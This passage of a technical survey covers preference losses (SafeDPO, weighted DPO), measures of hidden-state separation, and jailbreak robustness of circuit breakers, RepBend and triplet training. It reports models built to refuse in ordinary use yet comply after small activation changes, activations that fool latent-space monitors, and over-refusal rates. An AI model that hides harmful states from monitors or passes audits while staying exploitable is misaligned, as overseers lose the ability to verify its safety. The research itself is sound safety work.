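| Tülu 3 8B | 0.0061 | 0.0042 |

The change was between 43% and 75% larger on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. Saha and colleagues suggest that unsafe prompts trigger a formulaic refusal, while safe prompts require the model to stay helpful and within its norms, which may involve more reorganisation. They also raise the possibility that the safe prompts are richer in meaning.

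This is evidence against a narrow refusal filter, but only weak evidence for separation. Torsion before tuning was between 0.97 and 0.99, so every change was below 1%, although comparing a model with itself gave differences under 0.0001. A larger change on safe prompts could move them either away from unsafe prompts or towards them. Preference data for chat models also contain many ordinary requests, so the pattern may have nothing to do with safety. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, where the training concerned only refusal, the weight change acted mainly on unsafe inputs. Saha and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and have not tested whether the layers that changed most affect behaviour.

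### Repairing the preference loss

If poor data and poorly chosen losses are to blame, it should be possible to improve safety a great deal while still training only on outputs. SafeDPO starts from a flaw in datasets that rank responses by helpfulness: the more helpful response to a harmful request is often the harmful one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use a dataset that also labels each response as safe or unsafe, and they apply three rules before training:

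- If the chosen response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two change places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is left out.

SafeDPO then trains with the DPO loss, except that pairs with one safe and one unsafe response get a safety margin $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - \Delta\big)$$

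In the earlier DPO example, the rewards differed by 0.5, the loss was 0.474, and the factor that scales the gradient had fallen to 0.38. With $\Delta = 2$, the loss on the same pair is 1.70 and the factor is 0.82, so the model learns from the pair for longer. The term $\Delta$ resembles the margin of a contrastive loss, but it applies to a difference in log-probabilities instead of a distance between hidden states.

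Kim and colleagues prove that the relabelled data lead to the highest-reward model among those that never give an unsafe response, and that the margin does not change this optimum. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt. A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so real training can only approach the optimum.

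A learned safety model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's responses to the dataset's own test prompts as harmless, and GPT-4 classified 100% as harmless. Human raters gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943, compared with 0.43 for the starting model and 0.932 for Safe RLHF, a more complex method that trains separate models of reward and harm. The starting model scored higher on helpfulness, at 0.868 compared with about 0.50 for both safety methods, partly because refusing a harmful question counts as unhelpful.

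The results on XSTest depend heavily on the labels. The first three rows use the ordinary DPO loss on different versions of the preference data.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmless responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ranked by helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, ranked by harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
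| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Leaving out the bad pairs helped only a little. Swapping them teaches the model what to avoid, and on the main test this gave a high share of harmless responses even without the margin ($\Delta = 0$). Adding the margin to ordinary DPO without the swaps did not achieve comparable safety. But SafeDPO's over-refusal rate was 12.4%, about three times that of DPO trained on harmlessness. Kim and colleagues did not set out to measure hidden states, so their results support the claim that output losses can produce safe behaviour but don't show how.

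A different weakness of DPO appears when a response contains reasoning as well as an answer. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, compute one DPO loss from the reasoning tokens and another from the answer tokens, and add them with separate weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\mathrm{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{reasoning}} + w_{\mathrm{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{answer}}$$

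Suppose the model has learned to prefer the safe answer by a reward difference of 6, but the difference for the reasoning is still zero. Ordinary DPO adds the two, so its loss is about 0.002 and training has practically stopped. With separate losses, the reasoning loss is still 0.693 and its gradient has not shrunk. According to the summary of *Alignment-Weighted DPO* on Capital One's research site, the method puts more weight on whichever part of the output is most problematic.

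Before this stage, Hu and colleagues fine-tune the model on step-by-step explanations of why a request is or is not acceptable, mixed with ordinary tasks. They report that this step alone outperformed standard supervised safety training. They also report that the separate weights give more targeted updates than plain DPO, so the gains come from both the new training data and the new loss.

Other papers modify DPO to fix different problems. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*) analyze gradients and argue that the DPO loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. They split it into two objectives, one of which trains refusal directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*) blame overfitting and rebalance how the model learns from chosen and rejected responses. Yang,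 Nian and colleagues (2026, *Cat-DPO*) give each category of harm its own adaptive margin, because a model that looks safe on average can remain unsafe in a few categories.

### Disguised requests

The strongest objection concerns harmful requests that are disguised. Both averages in the divergence losses are taken over the training prompts. If a request wrapped in a story or a programming task appears in neither $\mathcal{D}^+$ nor $\mathcal{D}^-$, the ratio $R$ is undefined for it, and the theory does not predict which side of the boundary its hidden state will fall on. A model can classify every plain request correctly using features that a disguise removes.

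Hu and colleagues report that models trained with supervised tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback or DPO remain vulnerable to indirect and deceptive phrasing. They conclude from experiments that intervene on the models' internals that safety training often teaches a model to reject harmful prompts without reasoning about why they are harmful. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, DPO formed clear clusters, but successful jailbreaks landed close to the safe cluster. On Qwen2.5 7B, DPO more than doubled the separation between safe and harmful prompts, yet the suffix attack still worked 37% of the time.

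The $\chi^2$ loss brought that figure to zero on the same model and data, so preference losses can protect against at least one kind of altered prompt. But a suffix leaves the original request intact, whereas a story or a translation changes its wording throughout. SafeDPO's main tests also use openly harmful requests. A developer can add disguised requests to the training pairs, with refusals as the chosen responses. The theory then covers those disguises, but it gives no guarantee for new ones that an attacker invents afterwards.

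## Whether separation in hidden states indicates safe behaviour

The divergence theory predicts that preference tuning separates safe and harmful prompts inside a model, and several hidden-state losses train for that separation directly. Researchers treat separation as a good sign in both cases, but how good a sign it is depends partly on how they measure it, because the common measures can give conflicting results for the same vectors.

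### Ways to measure separation

The simplest measure is density-based separation (DBS), the score that Khanna and colleagues used for GRACE:

$$\mathrm{DBS} = \frac{\lVert \mu_s - \mu_u \rVert}{\sigma_s + \sigma_u}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the centres of the safe and unsafe clusters, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_u$ are the average distances of their members from those centres. The Dunn index penalises stray points more heavily. Khanna and colleagues' version divides the smallest distance between any two centres by the largest cluster diameter, where a cluster's diameter is the distance between its two most distant members.

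The Bhattacharyya distance, which Haldar and colleagues use, also takes the shape of the clusters into account. For normally distributed clusters with covariance matrices $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$, whose average is $\Sigma$, it is

$$D_B = \tfrac18 (\mu_s-\mu_u)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_s-\mu_u) + \tfrac12 \ln \frac{\det \Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_s \det\Sigma_u}} .$$

The first term measures the gap between the clusters' centres relative to their spread in that direction. The second is positive whenever the clusters differ in shape or size, even if their centres coincide. The measured separation is therefore above zero even if the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones only in how much they vary.

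In a two-dimensional example, four safe states are at $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and four harmful ones are at $(5,0)$, $(7,0)$, $(6,1)$ and $(6,-1)$. The two groups' centres are 6 apart and every state is 1 from its group's centre, so DBS is $6/(1+1) = 3$. The table shows how three changes affect the measures.

| Change | Distance between centres | DBS | Dunn index | Bhattacharyya distance |
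|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| The harmful state at (7, 0) moves to (27, 0) | 11 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| All coordinates grow tenfold | 60 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Only the second coordinate grows tenfold | 6 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 9.00 |

In the second row, one harmful state has moved further from the safe cluster. This nearly doubles the distance between the centres, but the other three measures fall by more than half because the harmful cluster is more spread out. The stretching in the last row need not change the output, so two models with identical outputs could have DBS scores of 3.00 and 0.55.

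The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this problem because stretching or shearing the whole space does not change it. But calculating it requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, researchers need either thousands of prompts or a way to compress the vectors first, and the choice of compression can affect the result.

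DBS can also be low for clearly separable groups when the hidden states have many dimensions. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the two centres differ by 6 in just one coordinate. A typical state is about 64 from its centre, so DBS is only $6/128 \approx 0.05$. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the centres puts only about one state in 700 on the wrong side. A linear probe can find that boundary, and the Bhattacharyya distance is large, at 4.5.

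### The indices inside AQI and AVQI

Two composite scores are meant to show how well aligned a model is from its hidden states alone. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, introduced the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which combines the Xie–Beni and Calinski–Harabasz indices. For two clusters with $n$ prompts in total, these are

$$\mathrm{XBI} = \frac{W}{n D^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CHI} = \frac{B}{W}(n-2), \qquad \mathrm{AQI} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CHI},$$

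where $D$ is the distance between the centres and $W$ adds up the squared distances of all states from their own centres. $B$ adds up the squared distance of each state's centre from the overall mean. The equal weights are the default.

Borah and colleagues combine the indices because they regard one as a measure of local compactness and the other as a measure of global separation. But when the two clusters have the same number of prompts, $B$ equals $nD^2/4$, so CHI is $(n-2)/4$ times $1/\mathrm{XBI}$. The two indices then differ only by a factor that grows with the number of prompts. For the eight states above, $1/\mathrm{XBI}$ is 36, CHI is 54 and AQI is 45. Counting every state twice raises AQI to 81, even though the states' positions haven't changed.

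Like GRACE, AQI averages hidden states over layers using weights trained to separate them, so a high score may be partly due to the choice of layers.

The Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index (AVQI) comes from Khanna and colleagues' paper on GRACE. Lower values are supposed to indicate a safer model:

$$\mathrm{AVQI} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}_{\text{safe, unsafe}}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}_{\text{safe, jailbreak}}}\right) + \frac{1}{\mathrm{Dunn}}$$

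The Dunn index here covers all three clusters, so its smallest distance may be the one between the unsafe and jailbreak clusters, which GRACE is designed to merge. If the largest diameter is 2 and all three centres are 5 apart, the last term of AVQI is 0.4. If the two harmful clusters then move to 0.5 apart, the term rises to 4. As defined, AVQI therefore penalises the arrangement that GRACE trains for.

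Khanna and colleagues also rescale AVQI so that the best model in a comparison scores 0 and the worst scores 100. Raw scores of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 50 and 100. Adding a fourth model with a raw score of 12 lowers the second model's rescaled score from 50 to 20, although the second model has not changed.

### The correlation with attack success

The best evidence that separation matters is that models with more separated hidden states tend to resist attacks better. Across five base models, Haldar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 between Bhattacharyya distance, their measure of separation, and attack success on SALAD, according to the summary on Paper Notes. A linear fit would therefore account for about two-thirds of the variation in attack success. They call the measure a statistically significant indicator of safety.

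The summary does not give the number of trained models used to calculate the correlation. Training each base model with DPO, KTO, BCO and KLDO would produce 20 models. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.93 to −0.59. But models trained from the same base are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The follow-up, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), lists the same measure for 22 trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B. In its figures, the correlation between separation and attack success is −0.75 for SALAD and −0.78 for the suffix attack. The low separation and high attack success of the on-policy versions explain only part of this. Among the 15 versions trained wholly or partly on fixed data, the correlation for SALAD is −0.84. (Correlations with the paper's average robustness score would be less informative, because separation itself makes up a quarter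 of that score.)

So separation helps somewhat to predict safe behaviour, at least for models trained in similar ways, but individual results can still fall far from the trend. The table compares four of the 22 versions. The Hellinger distance is another of the six divergences used to build losses.

| Training | Separation | Success of suffix attack | Success on SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger, on-policy | 6.44 | 30.2% | 70.4% |
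| Pearson $\chi^2$, on-policy | 6.31 | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon, hybrid | 12.13 | 14.1% | 48.8% |
| Pearson $\chi^2$, fixed data | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% |

The first two had almost the same separation, but SALAD requests succeeded four times as often against the first as against the second. The two $\chi^2$ versions resisted SALAD about equally well, although one had nearly three times the separation of the other.

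Even a perfect correlation between separation and safe behaviour would not show that increasing separation makes a model safer. Safety training tends to push the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests apart, so separation could be a by-product of the change that makes the model safer. None of the losses in these comparisons trained separation directly. A loss that does can increase it in ways ordinary training rarely would, for example by moving hidden states in directions that hardly affect the output.

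A direct test would be to train the same model on the same data with and without a separation term, then compare separation and behaviour. Varying the weight of that term would also help. If attack success kept falling as separation rose, with the rest of the training unchanged, the claim that separation causes safer behaviour would be much stronger.

### Separation in models without safety training

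Safe and unsafe text is also separable in models that have had no safety training. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested several frozen models. One was BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned to fill in missing words and cannot refuse a request because it does not write answers.

For each layer, the researchers computed the direction

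$$w \propto S_W^{-1}(\mu_u - \mu_s),$$

where $S_W$ measures the variation within the two groups. This direction gives the largest gap between the groups relative to their spread. They picked the layer where it best distinguished 100 validation prompts, then trained a linear classifier on that layer's states for 500 prompts, half of them safe.

They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. With one kind of classifier, BERT scored between 0.70 and 0.95 across 12 sets of prompts from areas such as finance, law and social media, and Llama 3.2 3B scored between 0.80 and 0.99. Finance, regulation and law were the easiest areas, while scores for social media were often in the 0.70s. ToxiGen, which contains subtle hate speech, was also difficult, with scores in the low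 to mid-0.70s even for the best text-generating models.

A model can represent the difference between safe and unsafe text without acting on it. A model that predicts text needs to distinguish a phishing email from a bank's genuine letter, whether or not it will later agree to write phishing emails. Separation in hidden states therefore cannot be evidence of safety training on its own. Researchers need to compare a model with its own base version, as *f-GRPO and Beyond* does.

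Ermellino and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each area and each language and tested it on prompts of the same kind, so the study does not show that all harm lies along one direction. They argue that what counts as unsafe differs between areas, which is a good reason for this design, but the study does not test how well a direction learned from finance prompts would work on hate speech.

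Clear separation may also help an attacker. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) calls this the "Paradox of Linear Separability" because a direction that lets developers control a model's behaviour can also let someone override its safety training. It also reports that linear probes for emotions were more accurate in models whose vectors had more than 2,000 dimensions. If safety follows the same pattern, larger models may have clearer safety directions that are easier both to monitor and to exploit.

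### Directions shared by safe and useful behaviour

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of directions that affects only safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the main directions of the difference. If those directions were specific to safety, removing them from later training updates should block harmful changes and keep useful ones.

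The researchers then trained the aligned models on maths problems, on harmful examples, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. They split each weight update into a part along the main safety directions and a part at right angles to them. The share along the safety directions was no larger for harmful updates than for useful ones. But in both useful and harmful training, updates along these directions had more effect than updates of the same size along random directions.

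One test with the mixed data kept only the part of Qwen2.5 1.5B's update that lay along half of the available directions. The model solved 55% of the maths test with the main directions and 52% with random ones, and its harmfulness scores were 1.80 and 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. The main directions therefore gave slightly more skill and slightly more harm. Removing the main directions from the mixed update lowered both. The findings also held for a model whose safety training consisted only of DPO.

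Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the search in hidden states. They passed maths prompts and harmful prompts from two datasets through the models, with 5,000 prompts from each dataset, and found the main directions of the last-token states. To compare two sets of directions, they used

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions. MSO (mode subspace overlap) is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the space spanned by the other, and 0 if they are all at right angles. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict. The two harmful sets did not always overlap most with each other, and in some models a harmful set overlapped more with the maths prompts.

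Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is "not linearly separable", but two groups of hidden states can share their main directions and still have a clean boundary between them. Suppose the harmless states are $(-10,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$, and the harmful ones are $(-10,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(10,1)$. The main direction of both groups is horizontal, so their overlap is 1, yet a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them perfectly. Ermellino's classifiers can therefore succeed in models where Ponkshe and colleagues find broad overlap, because a classifier can use a direction with little variation, which a list of the main directions would miss.

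The weight experiments are a more serious problem for methods that try to act on safety alone. If the most influential directions contribute to both safe and useful behaviour, a loss that moves harmful states along them is likely to disturb ordinary abilities too. That may be one reason circuit breaking and the triplet method need terms that preserve harmless behaviour. A narrow change could avoid the problem, but the main directions of the weight differences do not show where to make it.

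### Models that refuse but are easy to change

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models to demonstrate what they call the audit gap, the difference between the safety one can certify by observing a model and the weakness that appears when one intervenes on it. They trained a "dissociated" version of each of three chat models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Like the originals, these versions refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, but their training makes them comply after a small change to their hidden states.

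The table compares the original and dissociated versions. The first two tests only observe the models, and the other two intervene on them. In the second test, a linear probe assigns each response a probability of being unsafe, and the table gives the gap between the probe's average for compliant responses and for refusals.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B, original and dissociated | Llama 3.2 3B, original and dissociated | Qwen2.5 3B, original and dissociated |
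|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with plain harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's gap | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Complies after a small targeted change to hidden states | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful training steps until it complies 80% of the time | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

Random changes of the same size as the targeted ones led to compliance at most 12% of the time, so the dissociated models were not simply unstable. The dissociated Llama was also more vulnerable to one text-only attack, a search for an adversarial suffix, which succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful behaviours, compared with 16% for the original model. Jiang and colleagues did not try this attack on the other two models, and they do not claim that prompts alone are generally enough to exploit the weakness.

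The study shows that a model can have a near-perfect probe score without being robust. But a high score was easy to achieve because the probe learned to tell refusals from compliant answers using hidden states averaged over the response, and the words of the response already reveal that difference. Jiang and colleagues did not calculate AQI or the Bhattacharyya distance between safe and harmful prompts, so the study does not show whether those measures would also have missed the weakness.

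Other measurements inside the models did reveal the harmful behaviour. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the dissociated models' middle-layer states lay near those of an openly harmful version, and they moved back towards the original's only close to the output. Training had deliberately moved them there, and an auditor would need a harmful version of the model for comparison. Compared with using the originals' own middle-layer states, copying in those of the dissociated models raised the originals' compliance from 0% to 17% for Gemma, from 2% to 55% for Llama and from 13% to 43% for Qwen. The hidden states therefore carried the harmful behaviour, even though the dissociated models themselves refused.

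Jiang and colleagues propose a measure based on interventions, the Latent Vulnerability Score:

$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ S(y) - S(y')\big)}{\log(1 + \lVert\delta\rVert)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the hidden states, $S$ is a reward model's harmlessness score, and $y$ and $y'$ are the responses before and after the change. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals at the layer that training targeted.

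LVS is closer to what matters for safety than the distance between clusters, because it measures how much the behaviour changes. However, it also depends on the scale of the vectors. If harmlessness falls by 1.5 after a change of length 6.4, LVS is 0.75. In an equivalent model with vectors ten times as long, the same change would have length 64 and LVS would be 0.36. This dependence on scale matters little when comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, but it makes comparisons between model families doubtful. An openly harmful model also scores near zero, because its harmlessness is already too low to fall much further.

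Developers do not normally train models this way, and Jiang and colleagues present their models only as proof that the gap can exist. They also tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including one whose safety training had been removed. Of the four aligned models, only Qwen2.5 7B showed a significant weakness. It complied with 16 of 60 prompts after a change along a harmful direction and with 8 after a change along a random one. A Llama 3 8B model whose developers had hardened its hidden states barely responded to any intervention. The survey used only 60 prompts per model, so it could easily have missed smaller weaknesses.

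Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that models can behave harmfully while their hidden states look harmless to a monitor.

### Topic, dataset and style

A measure of separation can reflect any difference between two sets of text, not just a difference in safety. The 10,000 prompts behind AQI are an extreme case, because Borah and colleagues took the safe half from MMLU's exam questions and the unsafe half from other sources. One safe prompt is "Which planet is known as the 'Red Planet'?" and one unsafe prompt asks how to launder money without being caught. A model could place these far apart because one is a quiz question and the other asks for practical help. AVQI has the same problem because Khanna and colleagues used mixed datasets.

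Suppose that wrapping a request in an elaborate story moves its hidden state by 5 along the first coordinate, and that making it harmful moves it by 1 along the second. If all the harmless prompts are plain and all the harmful ones use the story, the centres of the two groups are $(0,0)$ and $(5,1)$, which are 5.1 apart. If the harmful prompts are plain too, the distance is only 1, so most of the original separation came from the story rather than the harm.

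A classifier can score well on held-out examples from the same datasets as its training data by relying on superficial cues in wording and structure. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, a LessWrong post, found that such cues often made AUROC scores within one distribution misleading. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, another forum post, raises the possibility that a single "harmfulness direction" is an artefact of confusing a text's style with its content.

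Different controls remove different cues:

| Possible cue | Control |
|---|---|
| Topic and vocabulary | Pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words |
| Source, formatting and length | Draw both groups from one source, match their lengths, and test on another source |
| Style | Include plain and disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests |
| Distinctions learned in pretraining | Measure the same prompts in the model before safety training |

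No single control is enough. Matched pairs can still differ in length or tone, and a classifier that transfers between two datasets may be using a cue that both share. Comparing a model with its earlier version shows what training changed, but training may have widened the gap between topics rather than between harmless and harmful requests. The correlations across losses have the same limitation, even if every model received the same prompts. Training a simple classifier on word counts alone also helps. If it does as well as one trained on hidden states, the hidden-state classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents harm beyond the vocabulary.

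Separation also depends on where in the sequence the hidden states are measured. Zhang and colleagues found that safe and harmful responses became harder to tell apart as generation went on, so a score taken at the end of the prompt may overstate how well they can be distinguished later.

Linear probes did well even in the earlier tests that paired plain harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, so topic and style cannot explain all of the separation. The separation is weaker for disguised requests, which a defence most needs to detect.

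## Whether hidden-state training makes models safer, and at what cost

Separation between hidden states does not reliably predict behaviour, so the case for hidden-state training has to rest on what the trained models write under attack and in ordinary use. Simko and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the main methods, testing their triplet method against circuit breaking and RepBend on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

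### The triplet method and its predecessors

The researchers ran text attacks on 80 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, with one attempt at each, and input-embedding attacks on 41 behaviours. They ran each embedding attack with six settings and counted only the most harmful of the six responses. The strongest text attack, REINFORCE-GCG, took about two hours of processor time per behaviour, so they used HarmBench's small validation set. The table shows success rates in percent according to two judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's.

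| Model | Text attack, HarmBench | Text attack, StrongREJECT | Embeddings, HarmBench | Embeddings, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 40.0 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75 | 3.75 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.25 | 6.25 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0 | 0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.75 | 2.5 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

All the methods made the model much harder to attack with text. In 80 attempts on each model, HarmBench's classifier counted 42 successes against the original model, 11 against circuit breakers, 9 against RepBend and none against the triplet model. The gap between RepBend and the triplet model is unlikely to be chance, although all 80 attacks could also fail against a model with a true attack success rate of nearly 4%. StrongREJECT's classifier counted only three successes against circuit breakers, too few to distinguish it from the triplet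 method.

The judges disagree far more about the embedding attack. They are 54 percentage points apart on the triplet model but only 10 points apart on the original model, which writes coherent answers. This fits Simko and colleagues' suspicion that HarmBench's classifier counts compliant openings followed by nonsense as successes. The lower of the two judges' success rates is therefore closer to how often an attacker gets usable instructions.

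The choice of judge also changes how the methods rank. RepBend resisted the embedding attack better than circuit breakers according to HarmBench's classifier, but worse according to StrongREJECT's. Adding hard negatives to the triplet method made the model more vulnerable according to HarmBench's classifier, but less vulnerable according to StrongREJECT's.

The attacker's settings matter almost as much. With one setting, attacks succeeded on 20% of behaviours against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, according to StrongREJECT's classifier. With another, the rates were 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers, so a test with only one setting could have put either method ahead. No single setting succeeded against circuit breakers on more than about 12% of behaviours, but taking the best of six for each behaviour raised the rate to 29%.

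For comparison, Simko and colleagues downloaded the circuit-breaking and RepBend models that each method's developers had released, rather than training their own. The compared models therefore differ in training data and tuning as well as in the loss.

### Which part of the loss helps

The ablation gives a cleaner comparison because Simko and colleagues trained every version on the same data. Every version includes the terms that preserve ordinary behaviour. The simplest otherwise only pushes harmful states away from their old positions, much as circuit breaking does. The second also pulls harmful states towards a common centre, roughly as RepBend does, and the full loss also pushes harmless states and that centre apart.

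| Version | Embeddings, HarmBench | Embeddings, StrongREJECT | Suffix search, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from old positions | 92.7% | 22.0% | 7.1% |
| Push, and pull to a common centre | 78.0% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| Full loss | 65.9% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Full loss with hard negatives | 75.6% | 4.9% | 0% |

(The suffix-search percentages correspond to 70 behaviours, although the paper gives the number as 80.)

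Pulling harmful states together seems to have helped most. It cut successful embedding attacks, as scored by StrongREJECT, from nine to three, and successful suffix attacks from five to one. Similarly, when Yousefpour and colleagues removed the corresponding term from RepBend, Llama 3 gave many more harmful responses. That term also draws harmful answers towards refusals, so part of its effect may come from this rather than from gathering the harmful states together.

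Pushing harmless and harmful states apart is the part of the method that most resembles an ordinary contrastive loss, but its effect on behaviour is unclear. Adding it lowered the number of successful embedding attacks from 32 to 27 according to one judge, but raised it from 3 to 5 according to the other. Successful suffix-search attacks fell from one to none. All of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

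Simko and colleagues nevertheless consider the extra term important, partly because of a test with translated and randomly capitalised requests. They measured how far the hidden states of the altered requests moved relative to those of the originals, and this ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.80 with the term. Because the ratio measures only movement in hidden states, the increase does not establish that the model refused more of the altered requests.

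### Weaker results on Mistral

On Mistral 7B Instruct, the triplet method's advantage over circuit breakers nearly disappears. The embedding attack succeeded against the triplet model on 14 of 41 behaviours according to StrongREJECT's classifier, compared with 17 for circuit breakers and 38 for the original model. According to HarmBench's classifier, the triplet model did worse than circuit breakers, with 40 successful attacks compared with 35.

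In an earlier test by Zou and colleagues, Mistral complied with 57.8% of plain harmful requests and Llama 3 with 12.4%, so Mistral had more unsafe behavior to correct. The settings may also have hurt Mistral's results, since Simko and colleagues reused the ones they had chosen for Llama. These include margins measured largely in Euclidean distance, which depends on the scale of a model's vectors. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral may need its own tuning.

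### How earlier claims held up

Zou and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuit breaking cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. The averages cover plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack that they had not used in training. Scores for conversation and general knowledge fell by less than 1%. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained against suffix attacks had an average attack success rate of 31.7%, and its conversation score dropped from 7.6 to 6.0 out of 10.

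*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the first robustness figures for circuit breakers were probably too high. The same seems true of RepBend. When Yousefpour and colleagues tested their Llama model, an embedding attack succeeded 3.3% of the time. Simko and colleagues attacked the released model with six settings and succeeded on 73.2% of behaviours, according to the same HarmBench classifier. The tests used different behaviours and numbers of attempts, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

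The evidence on how well circuit breakers resist suffix attacks is mixed. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 responded safely to only 65 of 100 suffix-attack prompts. In the triplet paper, an ordinary suffix search succeeded against circuit breakers less than 3% of the time. The two papers used different prompts and judges. *From Detection to Refusal* also may not have tested a faithful copy of circuit breakers, because it describes the method as steering inputs towards a fixed refusal direction, which the original does not do.

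Zhao and colleagues report that ES2, the March 2026 method that widens the distance between harmful and safe requests, substantially improves safety on several open models and leaves general ability largely unchanged. Their abstract contains no figures and no comparison with a model that received further preference tuning.

### Hidden-state losses compared with output losses

Meta had already used preference tuning on Llama 3 8B Instruct before anyone added a hidden-state loss, so the experiments test an addition to preference tuning. The original model's 52.5% shows that the first round left much room for improvement. But the experiments do not show that the addition had to involve hidden states. Another round of preference tuning with the same harmful examples and disguises might also have helped, and the main comparisons in the triplet and circuit-breaker papers do not include a model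 trained that way.

Yousefpour and colleagues come closest to filling the gap, with an appendix that compares RepBend with DPO and other training methods that use only outputs. One of these is NPO (negative preference optimization), which lowers the probability of harmful responses and needs no preferred ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. WildGuardTest contains both plain and disguised harmful requests. The third column shows how often the model answered harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The last column is a conversation score out of 10.

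| Training | Success, plain HarmBench requests | Success, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 15.5% | 92.0% | 7.84 |
| Supervised, on safe responses | 1.6% | 10.2% | 90.8% | 6.88 |
| DPO | 3.1% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 7.54 |
| NPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 43.2% | 7.79 |
| Circuit breaking, retrained | 3.8% | 7.9% | 89.2% | 7.74 |
| RepBend | 0.3% | 7.3% | 89.2% | 7.71 |

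DPO gave the lowest attack success rate on WildGuardTest, about a tenth of RepBend's, largely because the model refused so often. It turned down more than 70% of harmless requests, while the RepBend model answered them nearly as often as the original model did. Supervised training was about as safe as the retrained circuit breakers on WildGuardTest and led to no more refusals, but it made the model worse at conversation.

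On Mistral, DPO had the opposite problem. The DPO-trained model answered 99.6% of the harmless requests, but harmful requests from WildGuardTest still succeeded 36.5% of the time, down from 53.0%. With RepBend, that rate fell to 9.0%, and the model answered 93.6% of the harmless requests. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute DPO's uneven results to the quality of the starting model.

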